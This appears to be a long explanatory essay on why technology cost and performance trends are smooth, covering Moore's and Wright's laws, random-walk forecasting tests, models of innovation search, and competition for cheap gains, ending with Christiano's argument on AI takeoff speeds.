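# Why technology trends are smooth, and what it costs to run ahead of them

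## What a smooth technology trend is and what it means to run ahead of one

In 1971 an average microprocessor held 2,308 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a computer chip. In 2021 it held 58.2 billion. The count doubled about every 2.03 years, according to Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, and it stayed close to that pace throughout. Other technologies have improved in a similar way, most of them more slowly. Forecasters call the path of such a measure over time a trend, and they disagree about what keeps it steady. The disagreement matters because governments and companies sometimes try to reach a level years before the trend would. Doing so could be ruinously expensive, a matter of luck or fairly easy, depending on why the trend was steady.

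A constant percentage rate of growth is hard to see on an ordinary graph, where equal heights represent equal increases. The transistor curve stays near the bottom for about forty years and then rises steeply, with roughly half of the increase coming in the last two years. On a logarithmic scale, the same ratio always takes up the same height, so the doubling from 2,308 to 4,616 looks as large as the doubling from 29.1 billion to 58.2 billion. If every doubling takes the same time, the points lie on a straight line.

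A measure that starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate g follows x(t) = x₀·e^(gt), where t is the time in years and e is about 2.718. Taking the natural logarithm gives ln x(t) = ln x₀ + g·t, a straight line whose slope g is the yearly log growth. A measure that doubles every two years has a log growth of ln 2 divided by 2, or 0.347, and rises by about 41% a year. At slower rates, log growth and the yearly percentage increase are nearly equal. For example, a log growth of 0.1 is an increase of 10.5% a year.

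### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, described the chip trend in 1965. A chip then held about 60 components, such as transistors and resistors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015). Moore looked at the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. He wrote that this number had grown by about a factor of two a year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975 (passage reprinted in Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*). Ten doublings multiply 60 by 1,024, which gives 61,440. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) predicted that the doubling would slow to the now familiar rate of about once every two years by the end of that decade. At that rate, the count grows by a factor of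 32 in ten years instead of 1,024.

In the narrow sense, Moore's law is this regular doubling of components per chip. Forecasters also use the name for any constant yearly rate of improvement, usually in cost. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the general version as

p(t) = p₀·e^(μt)

where p is the cost of one unit and μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. They put the fall in the cost of solar modules since 1980 at about 10% a year, which makes μ about −0.105. At that rate a module that costs $1.00 now would cost 35 cents in ten years. Time is the only thing on the right-hand side that changes. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, spell out what follows if one takes this literally: progress depends on the calendar, and nothing that people control, such as research spending,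 makes any difference.

Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who studied the cost of airplanes, proposed it in 1936, and it ties cost to experience. Each time cumulative production doubles (all the units ever made, not this year's output), the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. The formula is

c = c₀·(Q/Q₀)^ω

where Q is cumulative production, Q₀ and c₀ are its starting value and the cost at that point, and ω is a negative number. The fall per doubling, which economists call the learning rate, is 1 − 2^ω. For solar panels it is about 20%, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, so ω is about −0.32. A panel that costs $1.00 per watt then costs 80 cents after one doubling, 64 after two and 51 after three, by which time the world has made eight times as many.

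The 20% is an average over several published studies. Our World in Data also calculates the fall from two data points, 0.3 megawatts installed at $106.09 a watt in 1976 and 578,553 megawatts at $0.377 a watt in 2019, which are 20.9 doublings apart. It gets 19.3% per doubling because it mistakenly uses an exponent of 0.31. The two endpoints imply an exponent of 0.39, which gives a fall of about 24% per doubling.

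Both laws can fit the same history. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that if cumulative production grows at a constant log rate r, the two laws are equivalent, with μ = ω·r, and cost data alone are not enough to tell them apart. For example, if ω is −0.32 and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls at a log rate of 0.11 a year under both laws.

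Taken literally, Moore's law implies that building more factories would not make prices fall any sooner, whereas Wright's law implies that it would, provided that production really causes the fall in cost. Under Wright's law, a buyer who wanted the price expected in five years ahead of schedule would have to raise cumulative production to 5.7 times its present level, the level it would reach after five years of ordinary growth.

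### Measuring a lead in years

A tenfold improvement is a big event on a slow trend and a smaller one on a fast trend. To compare the two, it helps to express a departure from trend in years ahead: the number of years the old rate would have needed to reach the same level. If a new product beats the level that the trend gave for its date by a factor F, and the yearly log growth was g, then

N = ln(F)/g

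This is the straight-line equation solved for time. The old trend multiplies the measure by e^(gN) in N years, and N is the number of years for which e^(gN) equals F. If the measure is a cost, F is the expected cost divided by the achieved cost.

A tenfold jump raises the natural logarithm of a measure by 2.303. If the measure doubles every two years, its logarithm grows by 0.347 a year, so the jump is 2.303/0.347, or about 6.6 years, ahead of the trend. If the logarithm grows by 0.1 a year, the same jump is about 23 years ahead.

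| Old rate of progress | Twofold jump | Tenfold jump | Hundredfold jump | Jump worth ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.0 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 1,024-fold |
| Doubles every two years | 2.0 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 32-fold |
| Log growth of 0.1 a year | 6.9 years | 23.0 years | 46.1 years | 2.7-fold |

The last column affects which advances count as jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, searched the history of technology for discontinuities. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* counts a single advance as a discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress, and puts advances of at least a hundred years in a higher class. A chip would need a 32-fold improvement in one step to qualify as a discontinuity, while a slowly improving technology would need less than a threefold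 one. Slow trends will therefore yield more discontinuities even if inventors in both fields make equally large improvements.

A development's lead over the trend is the number of years of progress it adds, minus the years since the last measurement. AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the lead is 95 years. By the same rule, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once has no lead.

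The figure's accuracy also depends on the estimate of the old rate. If log growth was 0.05 a year instead of 0.1, the 23-year lead becomes 46 years. When the earlier records are few or scattered, a new point away from the line is not very surprising, and AI Impacts uses the word "robust" only for clear departures from a well-established trend. N does not measure how long a lead will last. If a project gets 6.6 years ahead and all further progress stops, the old trend would have reached the same level 6.6 years later.

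### Four answers to why large departures are rare

Ridley, in *The surprising regularity of technological progress*, asks why technology does not improve in sudden jumps separated by stagnation, and why nobody can jump ahead. Large jumps do occur, but they are exceptions. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten that were each equal to more than a century of earlier progress. Ridley's question has four possible answers: large jumps cost too much, they are improbable, nobody gains from making them, or the choice of measure hides them. More than one may apply to the same technology.

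The best way to spend money on a technology depends heavily on which answer is right. For example, a programme might have ten times the usual budget and want to be five years ahead on a measure that doubles every two years. It would need to beat the expected level by a factor of 5.7.

If cost is the obstacle, the programme will get ahead of the trend, though perhaps by less than hoped, and its costs will rise faster than its lead. The first year gained may be affordable, but the fifth will cost far more. The cause is a structural constraint, which is a physical, economic or organisational limit that makes faster progress disproportionately expensive. If going twice as fast cost only twice as much, a rich sponsor could simply pay for it.

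Chip density, for example, has a physical limit. Components take up room, and once they are as close together as the manufacturing process allows, a better layout can't increase density further. In 1975, Moore thought some memory chips were near that point, and that cleverer circuits and devices could increase density by at most another factor of four.

By contrast, Moore saw nothing fundamental about the defects that spoil large chips. Manufacturers could keep reducing them as long as the gain justified the effort. The limit is therefore economic, and a project that wants fewer defects sooner must spend money that the market would not yet repay.

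The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* reports an organisational limit described by Mark Kryder, chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate. He says a company needs one to two years to conceive, design, prototype, test, manufacture and market an improvement. A prototype must be built before it can be tested, so ten times the staff will not finish in a tenth of the time.

The other three answers can hold without a structural constraint, so a straight line on a logarithmic graph does not by itself prove that such a constraint exists.

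A single invention is unlikely to put anyone far ahead of a smooth trend. Our World in Data attributes the falling price of solar panels to many small improvements to factories, materials, cell efficiency and module lifetime, among other things. If the cost of a panel were divided into ten equal parts, a remarkable invention that made one part free would lower the total by 10%, about one year of progress at the solar rate. To get ten years ahead, an inventor would have to eliminate six or seven of the ten parts at once.

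On this view, extra money buys extra attempts. The programme with ten times the budget can work on more parts and try more ideas for each, which improves its chances and may raise its average pace. But it isn't guaranteed to get five years ahead of the trend, and its result will be hard to predict from its budget. Two programmes that spend the same sum could get very different results, and a small team would occasionally make a large advance cheaply. Such an advance would count against the view that cost alone keeps technology on the trend.

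Firms may also be able to go faster but see no profit in it. A manufacturer that already leads its market has little reason to make its own products obsolete two years early. According to The Technium, IBM owned the patents on hard disks and from 1956 to 1991 improved their storage density by about 25% a year, a rate that kept its profit margins comfortable. If this is the general reason, a sponsor with other motives, such as a government at war, should be able to get several years ahead of the trend for not much more than progress usually costs. The old trend would reflect how much speed customers had been willing to pay for, and would be a poor guide to how hard the work is.

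The remaining answer is that a long smooth line may partly reflect the choice of what to plot. Nagy and colleagues point out that no single number captures a computer's performance, since it has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a cost. AI Impacts makes the same point about the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton. One could plot how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, the number of injuries or the price of cotton, and a new machine might multiply one of these while barely changing another. According to The Technium, when one measure flattens, people turn to another that is still rising. In chips, they went from components to transistors and then to transistors per dollar.

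This would mean that a smooth published trend is no reason for the programme with the large budget not to try to get ahead. It might get five years ahead on the measure it cares about, such as the speed of the single fastest machine, while the average cost of a calculation stayed exactly on trend. It would also have to judge the value of that lead carefully, because a real jump on a narrow measure can be worth very little to anyone who uses the technology.

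## How regular the trends are when measured

In the early 2000s the price of solar modules deviated far from its trend. Every technology's costs deviate to some degree. A gain that comes ahead of the trend should fade if something pulls costs back to the trend, and last otherwise.

### Two models of a noisy trend

Let y_t be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, and μ its average yearly change. In a trend-stationary series,

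y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

where e_t is a random shock that affects year t alone. The line y₀ + μt never moves, and each year's cost falls somewhere near it regardless of where the last one fell. In a random walk with drift,

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

so cost starts from wherever it stood the year before, moves by the average step μ, and then moves again by a random shock n_t. Adding up the steps gives

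y_t = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t)

which is the same line plus the sum of every shock so far. No shock ever drops out of the sum.

Suppose the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10 a year, and one year the cost comes in 30% below the trend line, which is a lead of 3.6 years. If the series is trend-stationary, the best forecast for next year is back on the old line, which means a 29% rise in cost. If it is a random walk, the best forecast for every later year is 30% below the old line, and the lead is permanent.

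A rebound of 29% is plausible if the low price came from a glut or a mistake in the records. It is not plausible for an invention, because engineers don't forget how to make the cheaper version. A real pull would more likely be gradual, with the technology improving slowly until the line caught up. To model this, let x_t be the distance from the line and let a fixed share of it disappear each year:

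x_(t+1) = ρ·x_t + a new shock

The series is trend-stationary with independent shocks when ρ is 0 and a random walk when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.9, the lead shrinks by a tenth each year and halves in six or seven years, although in the example the cost never has to rise for this to happen.

The two models also differ in how uncertain long-range forecasts are. Someone who knows the trend line can forecast a trend-stationary cost as easily twenty years ahead as one year ahead. In a random walk, the shocks accumulate, so uncertainty keeps growing the further ahead one forecasts.

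### Testing the random walk on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on yearly costs, most of them from a Santa Fe Institute database. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. Of these, 39 are chemicals and metals. The rest include memory chips, solar modules, televisions, beer and DNA sequencing. Half of the series have 15 or fewer yearly values.

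In the median series, cost falls by about 7% a year. The standard deviation of the yearly changes is also about 7 percentage points, so a typical shock is about as large as a year's progress. If the shocks are normally distributed, a technology like this gets more expensive in about one year out of six.

| Series | Yearly log change in cost (μ) | Size of a yearly shock (K) | Shock in years of progress |
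|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| DRAM (memory chips) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.8 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Polystyrene | −0.06 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Milk (United States) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line, K = 0.02 + 0.76·|μ|, where K is the size of the shocks and |μ| is the rate of improvement. The line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. They had known of no reason to expect this relation. When shocks are measured in years of progress, fast trends are about as regular as slow ones, and the transistor series is steadier than most.

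The model was tested by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year using only the data available at the time. Each forecast took the average of the latest m yearly changes in cost, usually five, as the drift and extended it from the latest observed cost. The forecast was then compared with what happened, and the process was repeated from the next year. A series of 20 years yields 105 forecasts in this way, and the whole collection yields 6,391 at horizons of up to 20 years.

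If costs really follow a random walk with independent normal shocks, the expected squared error at a horizon of τ years, in units of the estimated K², is

(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from future shocks, one for each year. The term τ²/m comes from the drift, which the forecaster has to estimate from m noisy changes. A mistake in the estimated yearly rate causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the horizon, so the square of that error grows with τ². The fraction in front allows for K also being an estimate. With five past changes and a horizon of ten years, the formula gives 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, so a typical error is 7.7 times K. Two thirds of the squared error comes from not knowing the drift.

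The real errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θ·v_(t−1)

where v_t is the new shock. If θ is positive, a good year tends to precede another good year, which statisticians call positive autocorrelation. With θ = 0.63 the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon, and the match at one year was just within the margin of error. The data strongly rejected θ = 0.

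If θ is 0.63, an unexpected 10% drop in cost leads on average to a further drop of about 6% the next year, on top of the usual progress. The cost therefore tends to move further from the earlier trend line, not back towards it.

Some of the effect may be an artefact of how people record costs. Many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk creates autocorrelation where there was none. Averaging a continuous random walk has the same effect as a θ of about 0.27. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ for each series separately and excluded eight doubtful results, the mean was also 0.27. They chose 0.63 because it reproduced the forecast errors, but their model doesn't explain the difference. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified.

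The test also depends heavily on milk in the United States, which has 79 years of data and supplies a fifth of the forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight does not change the overall pattern. They also found some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though few series are long enough to show this.

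### A forecast for solar modules

In 2013 solar modules cost $0.82 a watt. Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 past changes in that cost, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. The median forecast for 2023, ten years ahead, is 0.82 × e^(−1.0), or $0.30 a watt.

For the interval, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/33, or 13.0. The fraction in front of the formula is 32/30, close enough to 1 to leave out. The square root of 13.0 is 3.6, and multiplying by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.54 in the logarithm. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, a factor of 2.9, so it runs from 10 to 87 cents. With θ = 0.63, the 13.0 becomes 23.5, the standard deviation becomes 0.73, and the interval runs from 7 cents to $1.26.

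*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the cost of a module in 2023 at about 26 cents a watt in 2020 dollars, or slightly less in the forecast's 2013 dollars. The forecast's median was a little too high. The paper also reports that forecasts made by this method have so far mostly stayed within their 95% intervals. That is a fairly easy test to pass, because the upper end of this forecast's interval is 17 times the lower end. The interval extends the equivalent of 14 years of progress to either side of the median.

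Solar prices are unusually volatile. For the median technology, whose drift and K are both 0.07 and whose θ is 0.63, the standard deviation of the forecast error after ten years is about four years of progress, even if the forecaster knows the true drift. So chance alone will often put an industry a few years ahead of its earlier trend.

### Adding production to the forecast

Lafond and colleagues asked whether a forecaster would do better by looking at production as well as time. They used Wright's law in terms of yearly changes:

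y_t − y_(t−1) = ω(x_t − x_(t−1)) + η_t

where x is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω is the learning exponent and η is a shock. As in the random walk, shocks accumulate. They hindcast 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production did not grow.

Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's law, mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. It also had a large advantage in the test because Lafond and colleagues based its forecasts on actual later production, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. When one law produced a large error, the other usually produced a similar one.

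The two laws are equivalent when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. Its growth rate is usually close to constant, because cumulative production is much smoother than yearly production. If yearly production grows by 10% a year on average, and that rate varies by ten percentage points from year to year, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about two points.

The fitted exponents also depend on estimates of production before the data begin. Few series go back to the first unit made, so Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier production by assuming it had always grown at the rate seen in the data. For American milk this gives an exponent of −2.59, equivalent to an 83% fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production. But cumulative milk production was growing so slowly that a doubling would take about a century.

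### How selection makes trends look smoother

These tests cover only technologies that somebody chose to compile data on. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objects in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* that technologies which failed in the market never enter the data. The laws may therefore describe survivors well but be a poor guide to a young technology. Lafond and colleagues make a similar point about their own data, which come from published experience curves rather than a representative sample. Our World in Data says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples.

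Farmer and Lafond narrowed the collection further by requiring statistically significant improvement, which also removed noisy series. The costs of milk and corn in the United States both fell at about 2% a year. They kept milk, which had a K of 0.02, but dropped corn, which had a K of 0.17, because its yearly swings were so large that the decline might have been luck. The regularity of the 53 remaining technologies is therefore partly a result of how they were selected.

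The rule also used the whole of each series, including years that the hindcasts treated as unknown. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known which chemicals would still show a significant decline by 1972. Farmer and Lafond dropped half of the technologies at random, 10,000 times, and the errors grew with the horizon in the same way. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few series, but it can't correct a bias that all 53 share.

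Some series contain only records, such as the fastest computer or the most efficient solar cell so far. Such a series never gets worse, so setbacks appear as flat stretches, or not at all if the graph shows only the record-breaking years. Records can also make it look as if something pulled progress back to the trend line, even when nobody slowed down. Suppose a laboratory builds one extravagant machine five years ahead of the trend, and everybody else carries on as before. The record stays flat for five years and then rises again along the old line.

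Logarithmic axes make departures from a trend look small. The transistor counts from 1971 to 2021 cover 24.6 doublings, so on a graph 20 centimetres tall, a chip with half the expected number of transistors sits only 8 millimetres below the line. That distance represents a lag of about two years, which would be significant for a manufacturer.

A random walk with drift also looks straighter the longer it lasts. Over t years, drift moves the series by μt, while independent shocks add up to only about K·√t. If μ and K are both 0.07, the drift after 50 years is about seven times as large as the accumulated shocks. The graph would look fairly straight, even though nothing pulls the series back toward a line.

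People also change what they plot. The clock speed of processors, the number of basic steps a chip performs each second, rose quickly until the mid-2000s, then levelled off because faster chips ran too hot. Transistor counts kept rising, and most graphs of Moore's law now show those. Moore said in 1995 that his law had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper (graph paper with one logarithmic axis). A forecaster who extrapolated clock speed in 2000 would have been badly wrong, but graphs now rarely show clock speed.

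Even with a fixed measure, a smooth total can combine parts that follow different trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of building wind farms into turbines and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbines got about 4% cheaper a year. The average cost of everything else did not fall in almost three decades, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. If each part starts as half of the total, the total at first falls by 2% a year, but after 25 years it falls by only 1.1%. For this reason, they expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, where both parts have fallen by about 12% a year, they forecast that costs will keep falling.

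Analysts must also decide what counts as one technology. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, points out that forecasts from experience curves depend on whether building one design lowers the cost of others. Suppose the world has built ten gigawatts of these machines, including one gigawatt of a particular design, and then adds ten gigawatts of other designs. If experience with any design lowers the cost of all of them, the relevant cumulative production has doubled, and at a learning rate of 20% the particular design gets 20% cheaper. If experience with a design lowers only that design's cost, the particular design's cost does not change.

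### Does anything pull a technology back to its line?

Statisticians have standard tests for telling a random walk from a series that returns to its trend line, but Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series much too short for these tests. Lafond and colleagues tried such a test on the relation between cost and cumulative production and generally found no sign that cost returned to that relation. This is weak evidence against a return, because the test assumes there is none unless the data show otherwise, and with 15 data points it will seldom detect a slow one.

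Nagy and colleagues had earlier fitted fixed lines to very similar data, and according to Farmer and Lafond, their short-term forecasts were less accurate on average than those from a random walk. A random walk forecast starts from the latest cost instead of the line, so its better performance suggests that technologies that get ahead of their trend line keep at least part of that lead for a while.

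The size of the errors is more informative. The figures below are the expected squared errors of a ten-year hindcast based on five past changes, for different shares of a deviation disappearing each year. They are in units of K² and assume that K is known.

| Share of a deviation that disappears each year | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| All of it | 7 |
| Half | 14 |
| A tenth | 28 |
| None | 30 |
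| None, and shocks carry over with θ = 0.63 | 51 |

The errors that Farmer and Lafond observed fit the last row. If a typical technology lost its lead within a year or two, the errors would be far smaller. But 28 and 30 are so close that no test on these data could separate them, and a slow pull combined with shocks that carry over would be even harder to detect. Longer horizons help little, because only nine of the 53 series are long enough for even one 20-year forecast.

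Most of this evidence comes from one research group at Oxford. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together the group's past decade of work. A newer study from the group, by Baumgärtner and Farmer, does find a different kind of pull in wind and solar power. It compared countries by the cost of everything in a solar or wind farm except the modules or turbines, and found that countries cheaper or more expensive than the world average moved back towards it. For solar farms ρ was about 0.85, so half of a country's gap from the average disappears in a little over four years. For wind farms the study gives a ρ of 0.7, but also a time constant of five years, which would require a ρ of 0.8.

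At the solar rate, a country whose costs are half the world average should expect them to fall by only about 2% in a year when the average falls by 12%. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that this happens because countries learn from each other. Errors in the national figures could produce some of the same effect, since a cost recorded too low one year will usually look higher the next. In either case, a country's costs move towards those of other countries, while the world average can still drift. A country can therefore lose its cost lead without any reversal of the technology's past progress.

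The study models the world average of solar costs as a random walk, as the earlier work did. Baumgärtner and Farmer did not retest the global part of their model because they thought any test on two very short series would be meaningless. They did, however, model one global cost, the part of wind-farm costs that has not fallen at all, as returning to a fixed level, with a ρ of about 0.5.

Faster progress may be hard even when the data show no visible pull back towards a fixed line. A structural constraint may limit how far a technology can move in one year without reversing earlier moves. If every improvement needs a year or two of design and testing, for example, shocks will be small and leads will last, and the series will be a random walk with a low K. Hindcasts can therefore rule out a strong pull without showing whether larger steps are difficult. The K in the data also reflects what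 firms did on ordinary budgets. At that level of effort, if shocks are normally distributed, the median technology would make more than three years' progress in a single year only about once in 44 years.

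## Why large, cheap advances are rare

A year with three times the usual progress could be rare even if it cost no more than any other year. An industry may work on so many parts that good luck with some offsets bad luck with others. Great ideas may be much rarer than modest ones. Competitors may also have taken most of any cheap gain before anyone could make it in a single step. In each case, a large lead could still come at a low price.

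### Averaging over many parts

Suppose a technology has n parts that cost the same, and the yearly gain on each part has a standard deviation of s. The gain on the whole technology is roughly the average of the gains on its parts. If the parts improve independently, that average has a standard deviation of s/√n.

With 100 parts and an s of 0.5 in the logarithm of cost, the yearly shock to the whole technology is 0.5/10, or 0.05. Each part is very erratic, since its cost would be 39% lower than expected after a year one standard deviation better than usual. The whole technology would still be steadier than the median one in Farmer and Lafond's data, which has a yearly shock of about 0.07.

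If the logarithm of cost falls by 0.1 a year on average, then five years' progress in one year is a fall of 0.5, or 0.4 more than average. The cost of a single part would fall that much about one year in five. For the 100 parts together, a fall that large would be eight standard deviations better than average, which will practically never happen.

Parts seldom improve independently, however. A cheaper metal or better design software helps many of them at once, and a recession slows work on all of them. If each pair of parts has a correlation of q, the standard deviation of the total becomes

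s × √(q + (1 − q)/n)

Adding parts shrinks only the second term. If s is 0.5 and q is 0.1, the standard deviation can't fall below 0.5 × √0.1, or about 0.16, however many parts there are.

| Number of parts | Standard deviation of the total, independent parts | With a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.16 |

With 100 parts and this modest correlation, a year with five years' progress would occur about once in 130 years if the gains follow a normal distribution. Unequal parts also weaken the averaging. If one part makes up half of the cost, its swings alone give the total a standard deviation of 0.25, and the other 99 add little to that.

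The argument applies better to cost, which is the sum of the costs of the parts, than to other measures. The parts of a bomb or an aircraft don't each contribute a fixed share of its power or speed, and a single change, such as a new source of energy, can multiply either one.

### Searching for a cheaper design

Averaging takes the gain on each part as given. Models of search try to explain where it comes from.

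*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) builds on Muth's 1986 model of a single part. An engineer repeatedly tries new methods, each equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 1, and keeps a method only if it is cheaper than the current one. After t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), so it is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.05 after 19. A success halves the current cost on average, but the chance that an attempt succeeds equals that cost, so improvements become rarer as the part gets cheaper.

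McNerney and colleagues then link parts together. Replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, changes the cost of moving boxes and may also change the cost of the steps before and after. In the simplest version of their model, each part affects d parts, counting itself. An attempt at innovation goes as follows:

1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find the d parts whose costs depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for every one of them.
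4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise reject them all.

Suppose every part already costs a tenth of its highest possible cost. A change that affects one part then succeeds one time in 10. A change that affects two parts succeeds one time in 50, three parts one time in 222, and four parts about one time in 940.

Over many attempts, total cost falls in proportion to

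t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part, and equals 1 in the example above. This has the form of Wright's law, with attempts in place of production. If γd is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. If γd is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21%, close to the typical learning rate of 20%. The number of parts has no effect on this long-run rate. Links between parts slow a technology down, but extra parts by themselves do not.

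In real designs, some parts have many links to other parts and some have few. A part can improve whenever an attempt changes it, so how fast it improves depends on the easiest change that affects it. The technology as a whole eventually improves only as fast as its slowest-improving part, because the other parts keep getting cheaper until that one makes up most of the cost.

McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-part designs, 50,000 times each. In one design, four parts tied for slowest to improve. Those four came to make up most of the cost, but their fluctuations averaged out, so the total fell steadily. In another, one part improved more slowly than all the rest. Its cost stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply at random times, and the total cost followed the same pattern.

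How much averaging smooths progress therefore depends on how many equally bad bottlenecks a technology has. A machine with ten thousand parts could progress in jumps if a single part accounted for most of its remaining cost. But after a long flat stretch, part of a sudden drop in cost only brings the technology back to its trend, so the drop puts it less far ahead than the size of the drop suggests.

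McNerney and colleagues did not test the model on real designs. They propose doing so by counting the links in engineers' charts of a product and comparing the count with the product's past rate of improvement, though γ would be hard to measure separately. The model also keeps the design fixed and assumes that engineers learn nothing from earlier attempts. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. That omission matters for large jumps because a scientific discovery can make possible a kind of design that trial and error on the old one would never have produced.

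### Why most new ideas are small

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats ideas as recipes that combine existing ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. Researchers keep adding ingredients and learning how productive the new recipes are, and the economy uses the best one found so far.

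After K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the best is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of quality. The distribution does determine how much better the new best will be. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal or the exponential, very good recipes are extremely scarce. Suppose the probability that a recipe's productivity exceeds x is e^(−θx). The best of K recipes is then roughly the x at which this probability equals 1/K, which is

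(ln K)/θ = N × (ln 2)/θ

The number of recipes grows much faster than the number of ingredients, but the best recipe improves only in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows steadily by 2% a year, so does productivity.

A new record beats the old one by 1/θ on average, which is 3.6% of the best productivity with 40 ingredients and 1.8% with 80. With 40 ingredients, the chance that a new record is at least twice as good as the previous best is about one in a trillion.

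An earlier model by the economist Sam Kortum uses a Pareto distribution, which has a much fatter tail. The probability that an idea's productivity exceeds x is x^(−β). If β is 2, a quarter of record-breaking ideas would be at least twice as good as the previous best, however advanced the technology already was. Large, cheap advances would be common in any one technology, though the whole economy could still grow smoothly because its growth is an average over many products.

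In the model with large records, a constant number of them each year can keep growth steady, while in the model with small and shrinking records, the number has to grow exponentially. Kortum observed that American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the model with large records. But Jones finds that they received 186,000 in 2019, and that foreign inventors received about 204,000 more from the U.S. patent office.

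Changes in patent law could explain part of this rise. Jones therefore also looks at breakthrough patents, which other researchers had identified from their text as unlike earlier patents and related to later ones. The number of these patents per year rose more than twentyfold over the century. But it was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, as Kortum's model would predict, and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Jones thinks the evidence on the whole favours small ideas. It covers the entire economy, so it is weak evidence about the size of steps in any one technology.

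The steady growth also depends on the shape of the tail. Growth would accelerate if the tail were somewhat fatter, as in a lognormal distribution. With the thinner tail of a Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, productivity would rise by a constant amount each year, so the growth rate would dwindle. Jones also treats recipes that share most of their ingredients as unrelated draws, which is unlikely to be true of real designs because a small change to a good product usually gives another fairly good product.

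Researchers in the model must assess a rapidly growing number of recipes. Jones suggests that they can dismiss most of these immediately, much as chess grandmasters find strong moves without working through every line of play. If they can't, the model overstates how fast they search through the recipes.

### Competition for cheap gains

Random search leaves out the people who profit from a discovery. Christiano (2018) considers them in *Takeoff speeds*, where he argues that very capable AI probably won't arrive in one leap, because a slightly worse version would be easier to build and would have almost as large an effect.

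The same reasoning applies to other technologies. Suppose a machine that cuts the cost of some job by 90% is cheap to develop. A clumsier machine that cuts the cost by 50% would probably have been possible earlier, and even that would have made its owner rich. If many firms are looking, one will build the clumsier machine first. Others will copy and improve it, and the 90% machine will arrive as one more step in a series.

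Christiano makes a similar point about investors. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile to raise half as much to train one that would merely transform the world. The earlier investor would have made enormous profits for six months.

This argument allows for jumps in measures that nobody is trying to improve. Christiano notes that such features of technology change rapidly all the time. He explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees similarly, arguing that natural selection did not favour the ability to build technology as such, so there was no pressure for that ability to appear gradually.

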